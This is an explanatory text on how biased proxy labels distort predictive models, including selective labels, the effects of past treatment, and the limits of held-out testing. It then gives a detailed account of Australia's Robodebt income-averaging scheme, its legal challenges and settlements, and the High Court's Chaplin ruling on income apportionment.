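The example so far has assumed that every patient has a bill and that the hospital's earlier decisions didn't affect it. Real training data often record what happened after somebody made a decision. Guerdan and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram in which a past decision depends on the inputs X, which the model also receives, and on facts Z that only the human decision-maker had, such as what a caller told a social worker over the phone. The decision can then affect both the target and the proxy. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme, for instance, can improve the patient's health and increase the bill. The diagram doesn't specify the direction of causation between inputs and outcomes, since a disease can cause what appears in a medical history.

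From this diagram they derive five sources of what they call "target variable bias".

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target | A manager's review stands in for job performance |
| Intervention effects | The decision changed the outcome | Tutoring prevents a student from failing, so the student looks low-risk in the data |
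| Selective labels | The outcome is on file only after one of the possible decisions | Courts have re-arrest data only for defendants they released |
| Selection bias | The people who received that decision differ from the rest | A re-arrest model performs worse for groups that judges often refused bail |
| Confounding | Facts missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treats a patient more aggressively after a worrying test that isn't in the file |

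Measurement error can occur in any task. The other four require a decision that affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. They don't arise when a model estimates the nutritional content of a meal, because the estimate doesn't change the meal. Guerdan and colleagues point out that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use simpler tasks like this, while agencies mostly use models to inform decisions that are meant to change outcomes.

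### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

Past interventions can reverse a model's ranking of risk. Suppose 40% of children in one kind of family would come to harm without help, but social workers always visit these families and reduce the figure to 10%. In another kind of family, 20% would come to harm, and nobody visits. The recorded rates are 10% and 20%, so a model trained on them puts the second kind of family at higher risk. An agency that used the model to choose whom to investigate would stop visiting the families that gain most from visits. Coston and colleagues predict this outcome for child-welfare screening if developers ignore the effect of past investigations.

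*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a case from 1995, when Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, but another algorithm trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained that they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the predictions would have given these patients lower priority and withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

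The death records were accurate, and death was the right kind of outcome. But the doctors wanted to know how likely patients were to die if they all received the same care, and no hospital has records of that. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. Replacing spending with a measure of illness may fix a proxy of the wrong kind, but the algorithm would have learned the same rule about asthma from a more careful record of deaths.

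The relevant hypothetical depends on the decision. For a child-protection hotline, the label should describe what would happen without an investigation, and for a bail hearing, what the defendant would do if released. Tal considers the objection that machine learning only finds associations in real data, so it's unfair to fault a model for failing at something else. He replies that this confuses the label with the quantity it stands for. Metrologists, who study measurement, avoid this confusion with clocks. The official definition of the second assumes a caesium atom free from outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide, so they estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal would like developers to do the same for medical models.

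Tal's argument about what the label should mean seems right, but acting on it is much harder than the clock comparison suggests. Physicists have a well-tested theory of how stray fields affect caesium, whereas an analyst estimating what would have happened to patients without treatment generally has to assume that the data include every fact that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Coston and colleagues note that without that assumption, the analyst may only be able to calculate bounds on the estimate.

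### People with no label

A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it receives 100 applications, funds 60 and sees six defaults. The default rate is 10% among borrowers, but for all 100 applicants it could be anywhere from 6% if everyone rejected would have repaid to 46% if none would. More loans made under the same lending policy would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range due to the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar ranges for the average size of the worst losses, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the range relative to the cost of obtaining it.

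Developers often train and test on the labelled cases as if they represented everyone. Coston and colleagues report that, in lending data, differences in a model's performance between groups were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. In New York police data, a model could have equal error rates across groups among people officers had stopped but unequal error rates among the city's residents.

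Retraining can make the problem worse, because the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom have positive outcomes. Retraining on those cases raises the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, and there are no data from rejected applicants that could lower it.

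### Why test scores miss the fault

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and measure how well it predicts the rest. This detects a model that has memorised its training cases, but it doesn't detect label bias, because the test cases carry the same proxy label. The squared error on a test set is the average of (*f*(X) − Y)², which doesn't include the target, Y*. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that strong performance on held-out data can't establish that a model predicts the target.

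In the hospital's files, patients in group B cost 30% less than patients in group A with the same diagnoses. The same data could come from a second hospital where the model is right. Every input, bill and test score would be identical if spending there matched need and group B had milder cases of each disease. Somebody would have to examine the patients to tell the two hospitals apart.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a good score can conceal. The study covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered, because doctors withdrew life support or another fatal event intervened. Counting all of those deaths as failures to recover would largely teach a model to predict when doctors withdraw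 life support. Instead, three to five experts had reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued.

The researchers trained one neural network only on patients with known outcomes and another that also closely followed the experts' estimates. A hospital comparing their AUCs on patients with known outcomes would have seen almost no difference, since the scores were 0.882 and 0.884. But for patients without known outcomes, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by 41 percentage points on average, and the second's by 5. Closer agreement with the experts doesn't make the second network better. It gave low chances to patients who did recover, and its squared error on the known outcomes was more than three times as large. The experts may also share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*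 (2025) had already found that several reasonable ways of filling in such labels led to models with similar scores and materially different predictions.

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a check that doesn't require measuring the target. The analyst names a quantity the model should not be predicting, then tests whether the model predicts accepted proxies for the target better than it predicts that quantity. One of Coston's examples is a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will have above-median first-year grades. Its AUC was 0.63 for those grades and 0.89 for whether a student was white, which it had not been trained to predict.

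Coston's formal test, which compares prediction losses, also didn't show that the model predicted academic success better than it predicted race. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 93% of the students in the data were white. Forecasting a 93% chance of being white for every student would give an average log loss of about 0.25, while forecasting a 50% chance of above-median grades would give 0.69. A model with no information could therefore fail the test in the same way. The AUC comparison doesn't have this weakness, because AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is.

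Passing the test would not establish validity either. Coston notes that a model could predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The test also works only for wrong quantities that someone has thought of and recorded.

Without data on the target, or on another proxy free of the same bias, analysts have to rely on assumptions about how the label arose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives detailed assessments of health needs as an example of data that practical barriers prevent organisations from collecting. The hospital could assess a few hundred patients from each group and compare their needs with their bills.

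## The Australian inquiry into income averaging (Robodebt)

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used averages of annual income from tax records to bill hundreds of thousands of people for benefits it believed it had overpaid. In August 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, an independent inquiry that can compel evidence, to find out how this had happened. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the commission and delivered its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* in July 2023.

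An inquiry with these powers is well placed to establish how a system worked and why officials built it that way. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission, the government handed over more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses appeared at the hearings. Holmes and her staff could trace the averaging rule through emails and successive drafts, which outside researchers seldom get to read. This evidence is much less useful for estimating the share of debts that were wrong, which would require recalculating a random sample of them.

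DHS paid benefits and recovered overpayments, mostly under the name Centrelink. A separate department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for social security policy and legislation. The idea for the scheme came from DHS, and DSS objected to it from the start.

### From tax total to debt notice

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the Commission's own overview, describes how DHS used computers to compare the income each recipient had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The government later extended the scheme to every year up to 2017–18.

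When the two figures differed, DHS wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain the difference. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", although DHS was not using any of its legal powers to demand information. Officials had taken advice on behavioural science, and they left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to use the website.

To contradict the employer's figure, a recipient needed evidence of what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business or were unhelpful, and some people were reluctant to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. Centrelink refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements, according to evidence described in Community Legal Centres Australia's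 *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

DHS averaged the employer's total if the recipient did not reply, gave an explanation that did not account for the difference, or agreed with the total. People who logged on saw the employer's name, the amount and the dates of employment, and many confirmed them because the amount was what they had earned that year. Nobody had warned them that DHS would spread the money across the whole period. The warehouse worker in the earlier example could have triggered the false debt by truthfully confirming that her employer had paid her $26,000.

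The system usually spread the total over the period of employment that the employer had entered, so the divisor was not always 26. Employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. The size of a person's debt could therefore depend on how carefully the employer had filled in the dates.

If the averaged figure for a fortnight was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, DHS concluded that it had overpaid them. It sent a debt notice that did not explain the calculation. It deducted the money from the payments of people still on benefits and required everyone else to agree to a repayment plan. People who did not respond could be contacted by debt collectors or lose their tax refunds. A law passed in 2016 removed the six-year time limit on recovering these debts and allowed officials to stop some debtors from leaving the country, according to the Attorney-General's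 Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

DHS could also add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", but recipients were liable for it only if they had failed to report a change in their income. DHS appears to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report one. The annual total thus served as a proxy for both what the person had earned in a fortnight and whether they had broken the reporting rules.

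Some of the other faults were ordinary software errors. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some jobs twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Even if programmers had corrected these errors, the averaged debts would still have had no sound basis.

### How the scheme departed from earlier practice

For years before 2015, DHS had compared its records with the tax office's, and officers had investigated the most suspicious discrepancies. The Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* lists several changes. The most important was that DHS now treated the tax figure as its primary evidence of income and could base a debt on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. This shifted the burden of proof from the officer, who previously had to establish that a debt existed, to the recipient, who had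 to show that it didn't.

Averaging itself had been uncommon. Under the new scheme it became automatic whenever DHS had no alternative information that it accepted.

DHS also began looking back over several years at once. Officials reasoned that if past years contained hundreds of thousands of discrepancies, there must be many uncollected debts. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment. It added that the 20,000 files staff had already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. DHS had ranked the remaining files as lower risk, so a high rate of debts among them should have made someone suspicious of the method.

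A trial in May and June 2015 gave an early indication of how often DHS would end up averaging income. DHS wrote to 1,000 recipients and then another 1,600, with staff doing the work of the unfinished website. About 60% did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department, far more than officials had assumed in the budget. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, but a later email recorded that it would not go to her. The Commission could not tell whether she had heard the results another way.

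Some people didn't reply because DHS wrote to them years after they had left the benefit system, at old postal addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. Others didn't understand what they had to do. When the online version opened fully in September 2016, DHS went from a trial of around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notifications a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

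Ministers and officials made changes after heavy press criticism that summer. DHS suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews from February to August 2017, and a staff member now had to take a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. This step gave the staff member no more information about when the recipient had worked. The scheme was also renamed, and renamed again in 2018. But DHS still used averages in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

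### Whose income was steady

In *Report to the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, examined whether recipients' earnings were regular enough for averaging to work. The Commission requested the analysis but published it with a note that the views were Whiteford's own. Whiteford used records of people's earnings and time on benefits that the Department of Social Services had supplied. Because these records include people who never complained, the analysis is stronger evidence about recipients in general than the testimony of those who came forward.

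According to ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, the main result was that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income throughout the period. The percentages given earlier for each payment type come from the same data.

Income averaging was hardest on students and casual workers. A student who finishes a course in November and starts a full-time job in January has both student payments and a graduate's wages in the same tax year, which runs from July to June. Unless the new employer enters the right starting date, averaging moves about half of those wages into the months of study. Casual workers face the same problem whenever their shifts change, and someone who has had five short jobs has to ask five employers for payslips.

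DHS had reason to expect irregular earnings among people on benefits, because government policy encouraged them. Since 1980, as Whiteford explained in The Conversation, governments had amended social security legislation more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. One measure, the Working Credit, applied to unemployment and other payments, and students had a more generous version called the Income Bank. DHS nevertheless adopted a method that treated irregular earnings as a sign of undeclared income.

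The Commission also asked Whiteford whether anyone could have identified the problem in 2015. He thought the conflict with long-standing policy should have been obvious from the start. He told ANU Reporter that when he first warned about averaging in 2017, he had thought officials "can't possibly have done that".

### How many of the debts were wrong

In 2014, DHS analysts compared debts calculated by averaging with the accurate amounts that staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. This is the most direct evidence of inaccuracy that the Commission uncovered, and it shows that DHS had grounds for doubting the method before Cabinet approved it in March 2015.

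The 95% figure is easy to misread because it counts every difference, so a debt that was wrong by $5 counts the same as a debt that should not have existed. It also doesn't separate debts that were too high from those that were too low, or show what proportion of people owed nothing.

The public argument in early 2017 centred on DHS statistics showing that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate, while DHS denied that its letters contained errors. The statistics didn't measure accuracy. The 20% were people who had managed to explain the discrepancy or for whom it had made no difference. Many of the remaining 80% had received an averaged debt, and the statistics didn't show whether those debts were correct. In the next version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended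 up without a debt. That doesn't show that the method had become less accurate, since more people may have reached a member of staff or found their payslips.

The number of refunds does not show how many debts were wrong, because the government eventually cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, including any that were correct. The Commission accepted that some recipients had been overpaid. It also said that some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debts, but it could not say how many.

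The testimony may also be unrepresentative, because people who had suffered most were probably more likely to make one of the 1,099 submissions. The Commission was careful not to assume that the staff who gave evidence were typical. To find an error rate, someone would have had to draw a random sample of averaged debts and get the payroll records for each. DHS had the legal power to do this throughout the scheme. A few hundred cases would have been enough for a useful estimate, and checking them would have cost very little compared with what the government eventually paid.

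### People, money and harm

The scheme's totals are much better documented than its accuracy. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, from 2020 the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Refunds went only to people who had already paid something, so they did not reach everyone affected. When the Royal Commission's report came out, the responsible minister, Bill Shorten, put the number of victims at 433,000 (The New Daily, 2023). A government statement that month, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put it at more than 500,000.

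Successive budgets projected that Robodebt would save $4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme saved an estimated $406 million but cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of about $565 million. By June 2026 the total cost to the government had passed $2.4 billion after several class actions, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This figure evidently includes costs that the Commission's estimate of the net loss left out.

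The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts. It concluded that a third death appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, could not say how many, and the Commission acknowledged that it was difficult to see how anyone could reliably collect that figure. Other recipients described anxiety, lasting distress and the shame of an accusation they could not disprove. Some staff were harmed too, including one who told the Commission that they had heard several suicide attempts over the telephone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

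Some of these harms also affected people who had been overpaid. They could receive an unexplained bill for thousands of dollars, years after spending the money, with no way to check the amount. People who owed nothing could spend weeks searching for old payslips to prove it.

### The defence that nothing had changed

DHS and its ministers defended the scheme mainly by saying that averaging was a long-standing practice and that officials used it only as a last resort, after giving recipients the chance to correct the figure. The last-resort argument reflects a reasonable concern, since people who had hidden their wages would have a strong reason not to reply if a benefits agency could do nothing when they ignored its letters.

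The first claim was true only in a very narrow sense. Staff had averaged incomes before 2015, and the Social Security Act allows it in particular circumstances. But according to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission found that staff had done this relatively rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable.

DHS's planners acknowledged in a June 2014 minute that averaging would have to apply in a wider range of circumstances than the department's policy then allowed. They suggested overcoming this obstacle by promoting the benefits to third parties, who would face a lighter regulatory burden. In practice, the job of looking up old payroll records for DHS would move from employers to recipients.

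Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister, told the Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice and a "foundational way" in which DHS worked. The Commission rejected this evidence as untrue.

The second claim, that averaging was a last resort, has a similar problem. Recipients could correct the figure online, and those who had the right payslips could avoid an averaged debt. But "last resort" ordinarily means that someone has tried everything else, and DHS chose not to ask employers, although it had done so before 2015. Averaging was also so common that it is hard to call it a last resort. DHS's trial had shown that most people would not respond, and in early 2017 the online process ended in an averaged debt for three people in four.

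Officials also said that they were using the best evidence available. The Commission replied that this phrase has no particular legal status, since a decision needs evidence that can support it. This point seems decisive, because a recipient's silence may justify further investigation, and perhaps suspicion, but contains no information about which fortnights they worked.

### The legal advice

The government's lawyers had raised this problem before the scheme existed. The Commission assembled a series of legal opinions, most of which were not public while the scheme was running.

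| Date | Source | Advice on averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's in-house lawyers | Debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation | DHS continued to develop the proposal |
| Early 2017 | A DSS lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice | DHS could average "as a last resort" | DSS used the advice to defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The legislation did not permit it | DSS paid the bill but left the advice in draft |
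| March 2019 | The Australian Government Solicitor's office | Averaging could not prove a debt where income had varied | DHS took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | An average could not establish a debt without evidence of steady income | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

In January 2015 DSS told DHS that the proposal would need new legislation. DHS then produced a draft for ministers that no longer contained the words "averaging" and "smoothing". The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February mentioned a need for legislative change, but a reader could not easily have seen that averaging was the reason. By 3 March officials had written a Cabinet submission saying that no legislation was required. The version that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March stated that there would be "no change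 to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it.

The Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought DHS had dropped averaging. The submission still proposed 866,857 reviews, with projected savings of $1.1 billion, compared with $1.2 billion in the February brief. Without averaging, officers would have had to investigate those cases individually, and DHS had been managing only 20,000 a year. An audit of the finished software could have found averaging in the code, but it took an inquiry to establish from the drafts that officials had removed it from the description.

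The government wanted to save money, and Morrison had said publicly that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission described public servants under intense pressure to deliver what ministers had asked for, and found that people who thought the proposal was immature either kept quiet or were not heard.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated complaints about the scheme and asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS handed over only the favourable opinion from that year. When the Ombudsman pressed for more, DSS supplied the 2014 advice and explained that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. The Commission found this explanation false, because recipients could already correct the figures under the original proposal. The explanation also made no sense as a legal argument, since giving recipients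 the chance to correct an average doesn't make it lawful to use the average.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report left open whether averaging had legal authority, but said that the scheme's rules accurately captured the legislative requirements. It also concluded, as quoted in an earlier section, that the debts were accurate on the information available to DHS. Officials had misled the investigation that led to this conclusion. Ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the debts were sound. In 2019, a new Ombudsman planned to discuss legality in a follow-up report, but removed the passage after Renée Leon, then head of DHS, wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain".

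Meanwhile, recipients were appealing their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members set debts aside, including in a decision of 8 March 2017, because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned. DHS could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal for an authoritative answer. Instead, it corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had no way of knowing about them.

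### The Amato case

Two women challenged income averaging in the Federal Court. One of them, Madeleine Masterton, applied in February 2019 for a review of her debt. DHS recalculated the debt using other evidence and found that she owed nothing, which allowed it to end the case without a ruling on averaging. The Commission concluded that DHS had recalculated the debt for that purpose.

Deanna Amato applied to the court in June. By October the government's barristers were advising that it had no properly arguable defence, and in November it settled. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the court declared as part of the settlement that averaged income information from the tax office could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The court made the declaration without a contested trial because the two sides had agreed to settle.

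The declaration is about proof, and does not mean that every averaged figure was wrong or that the recipients had reported their income correctly. Before DHS could demand money back for a fortnight, it needed evidence of the recipient's income in that fortnight, and the average provided none. According to the Solicitor-General's opinion of September 2019, an average could support a debt only if other evidence showed that the person had earned a consistent income over exactly the period that the employer had reported.

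On 19 November 2019, shortly before the Amato settlement became final, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averages. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a claim for the money already collected, and it then announced the refunds. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a briefing by Australia's banking regulator, records that Morrison, by then prime minister, had apologised for the scheme earlier that month.

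### Settlements and later findings

Recipients had started a class action on the day of the November 2019 announcement. Its first named member was Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than $14,000. The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The Commission's report three years later revealed much more about what officials had known, including legal advice they had kept from the Ombudsman.

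The Robodebt Royal Commission's report made 57 recommendations. According to Services Australia, the government accepted 56 of them in November 2023, some only in principle. Several of the recommendations would make a bad proxy easier to notice. The commission wanted agencies to write down the assumptions and data behind any new compliance measure, and to open the rules of automated systems to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. None of the recommendations specifically requires an agency to compare its inferred figures with a sample of real ones before it sends out bills, the test that would have exposed averaging most quickly.

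A sealed chapter of the report referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The chapter's findings about them became public in 2026, when the NACC quoted them in its own report. After interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses, the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be prosecuted, because key admissions they made to the investigators are not admissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

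The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. This doesn't overturn everything the royal commission said about them. The commission had found that Campbell knew the Cabinet submission was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal position had changed. The anti-corruption body applied a statutory definition of corruption to particular events, and an official can fail badly at a job without meeting that definition. In one case, though, the two bodies seem to have read the evidence differently. In the sealed chapter, the royal commission said that Catherine Halbert, another DSS official, had knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The later investigation found no corrupt conduct by her.

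The government also settled an appeal in the class action, and a court approved the settlement in June 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. Those who represented the group in court will each receive between $20,000 and $25,000. This compensation is in addition to the refunds people had received since 2020.

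A lump sum of that size could have counted as income and reduced the payments of anyone still on benefits. The government promised to exempt the compensation from income tests and tax. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September 2026, and it received royal assent the next day, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks Australian legislation. OPAX's summary of the bill covers the income tests for social security and veterans' payments, and rules that would have let the government recover some of the compensation, but it does not mention tax. The compensation is due to be paid before the end of 2026.

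## Court rulings and reviews on which period income belongs to

The Amato settlement rested on the fact that an annual average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But even an official who has every payslip may not know which fortnight a wage belongs to. A shop worker may work a shift on a Monday and be paid for it ten days later, in a different benefit fortnight. The law determines which date counts, so the target quantity depends on the legislation as well as on when the person worked and was paid.

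Some laws count income when people earn it, others count it when they receive it, and some let officials average it, so whether averaging is correct depends on the law. Court rulings and official reviews are good evidence of which method a law requires. They are much weaker evidence of how often an agency gets the amount wrong, because a court decides one person's case and reviewers tend to hear from people the system has harmed.

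### A working week that fell in two fortnights

In 2014–15 Matthew Chaplin had a casual job at an Australian grocery store while receiving Youth Allowance, a benefit for students and young jobseekers. The High Court of Australia described the mismatch between his benefit fortnights and his working weeks in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). Each benefit fortnight ran from a Thursday to the second Wednesday after it. His working weeks ran from Monday to Sunday, and the store paid him on the following Thursday. The payslips showed his hours and rate of pay, but not which days he had worked.

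He was supposed to report his gross pay for the work he did in each benefit fortnight, but he reported the after-tax pay on his two latest payslips. In April 2019 the Department of Social Services (DSS) learned from tax office data that he had earned more than he reported. In October 2019 he received a notice for a debt of $911.98. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, write that when officials asked the store which days he had worked, it had no record of them.

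One of Chaplin's payslips shows why it was hard to assign his income to a benefit fortnight. He earned $473.55 in the week from Monday 4 to Sunday 10 August 2014, but one fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August. He might have worked all his hours in that fortnight, all in the next, or some in each. The store paid him on Thursday 14 August, in the second fortnight. About every second payslip had the same problem, because weeks like this alternated with weeks that fell wholly inside one fortnight.

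Officials had calculated the original debt by *income apportionment*, which spreads the pay on a payslip over the benefit periods it overlaps, without evidence of the days worked. For this payslip, $473.55 over seven days comes to $67.65 a day, with three days in the first fortnight and four in the second. By the time the case reached a tribunal, DSS had accepted that apportionment was unlawful and wanted to count such pay on the day Chaplin received it. Chaplin argued that it should not count at all.

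| Method | Counted in the fortnight to 6 August | Counted in the fortnight from 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Income apportionment | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Payday | $0 | $473.55 |
| Chaplin's argument | $0 | $0 |

The payday method is not obviously more accurate than apportionment. If Chaplin did all that week's work by Wednesday, apportionment puts $270.60 in the wrong fortnight and the payday method misplaces all $473.55. If he did it all from Thursday on, the payday method is right and apportionment misplaces $202.95. Without knowing his shifts, a statistician might well prefer apportionment, but the courts had to decide which method the law allowed.

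### "First earned, derived or received"

The legislation required officials to count income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". Both sides agreed that Chaplin had earned his wages on the days he worked, and that the wages belonged to the fortnight containing those days if officials could identify it. Chaplin's lawyers said that if officials could not, they had no fortnight in which to count the wages and had to leave them out. DSS said that officials should then use the earliest fortnight in which they could be satisfied that he had earned *or* received them.

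Before the case reached the High Court, judges and tribunal members had given several different answers. According to Rudge and O'Donovan, the first tribunal member rejected the payday method and held that apportionment was lawful, although the government had already conceded that it wasn't. A second tribunal decided that Chaplin had earned each week's wages only when the week ended, on the Sunday, and set the debt at $806.16. The payday method gave the same amount because, when a week straddled two fortnights, both the Sunday and the payday fell in the later one.

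Three Federal Court judges then rejected the Sunday theory, but two of them let the $806.16 stand because they thought another provision allowed officials to fall back on the payday. The third, Justice Kennett, dissented. He thought the law gave a single correct answer for each fortnight, which could not "wax and wane" with whatever evidence survived, and that an official who could not work out that answer could not be satisfied that the debt existed.

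On 17 June 2026, five High Court judges unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal. They read the rule as an instruction to an official carrying out a calculation, who has to form an opinion from the information available. They thought that ignoring money Chaplin had certainly received would be inconsistent with the instruction that income "is to be taken into account". Under the legislation, officials are also meant to deliver payments promptly and at reasonable cost, which the judges weighed against a reading that would require long inquiries into old shifts. They concluded that "first" meant the first event that the official could be satisfied had occurred, which was the payday when the timing of the wages was unknown.

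On this reading, the target quantity depends partly on the evidence. Two people who worked the same shifts for the same pay can have different entitlements if one kept a roster and the other has only payslips. Kennett had objected to this. The High Court replied, correctly, that other steps in the calculation already depended on an official's opinion, but an opinion about whether two people are a couple seems different from a gap in a shop's records. The stronger point in the court's favour is that Chaplin's reading would have removed about every second week's wages from the income test, and it's hard to believe that Parliament intended that.

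### Who should lose when nobody knows

Rudge and O'Donovan, two Australian legal scholars, published their argument before the High Court ruled. They saw the case as a dispute about who should bear the consequences of missing evidence, and thought it should be the government. A debt exists only if a person was not entitled to a particular payment, so in their view an official has to establish this for a particular fortnight, and showing that the person under-reported their income over a year is not enough. When income was earned can also change the amount owed, because students build up credits in low-income fortnights that they can use later.

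The Federal Court majority had relied on a principle from a 1722 case. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who refused to give back the stones. Because the goldsmith's wrongdoing had made it impossible to value them, the court resolved the doubt about their value in the boy's favour. The majority thought that Chaplin, who had misreported his income, should likewise bear the consequences of the gap in the evidence. Rudge and O'Donovan replied that this put the government in the boy's place. Chaplin had handed over all his payslips, which had never shown the days. Officials had legal powers to demand records at the time and didn't use them. Employers have to keep pay records for only seven years, while the government no longer has a time limit for recovering these debts.

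One detail in the judgment counts against them. Chaplin was required to report what he had earned for work done in each benefit fortnight, but he reported the figures for two payroll weeks. If he had reported as required, officials would have had his own record from the time of how much of his pay for each week that straddled two fortnights belonged to each. His mistake about the period, unlike his mistake about tax, helped create the gap. The High Court did not rely on the goldsmith's case, but it said that people should not benefit from failing to supply information they were required to give.

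Rudge and O'Donovan's argument is much stronger for people who reported correctly. When officials recalculated a sample of 420 debts, they found that staff had used apportionment in 399 of them, whether or not the person had reported accurately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found cases in which staff apportioned wages even though they had confirmed evidence of when the person earned them, so they did not need a rule about missing evidence.

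Neither side proposed the compromise of calculating the debt under every division of the wages that the payslips allow and claiming only the smallest. This would have counted all of Chaplin's income while giving him the benefit of the doubt about its timing. The legislation may not have permitted this, since the High Court read it as prescribing one fortnight for each payment.

The ruling does not support Robodebt's method. It covers income that an official is satisfied someone received in a particular fortnight, and an annual tax total shows neither when the person was paid nor when they worked.

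### Income apportionment and the 2025 Act

Apportionment was in use long before Robodebt. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) dates the practice from at least 2003 to 2020, while a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* dates its start to the early 1990s. The law then allowed officials to spread wages over the days within a single benefit fortnight, but not into another fortnight. The minister called the practice a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" that had spared recipients some paperwork.

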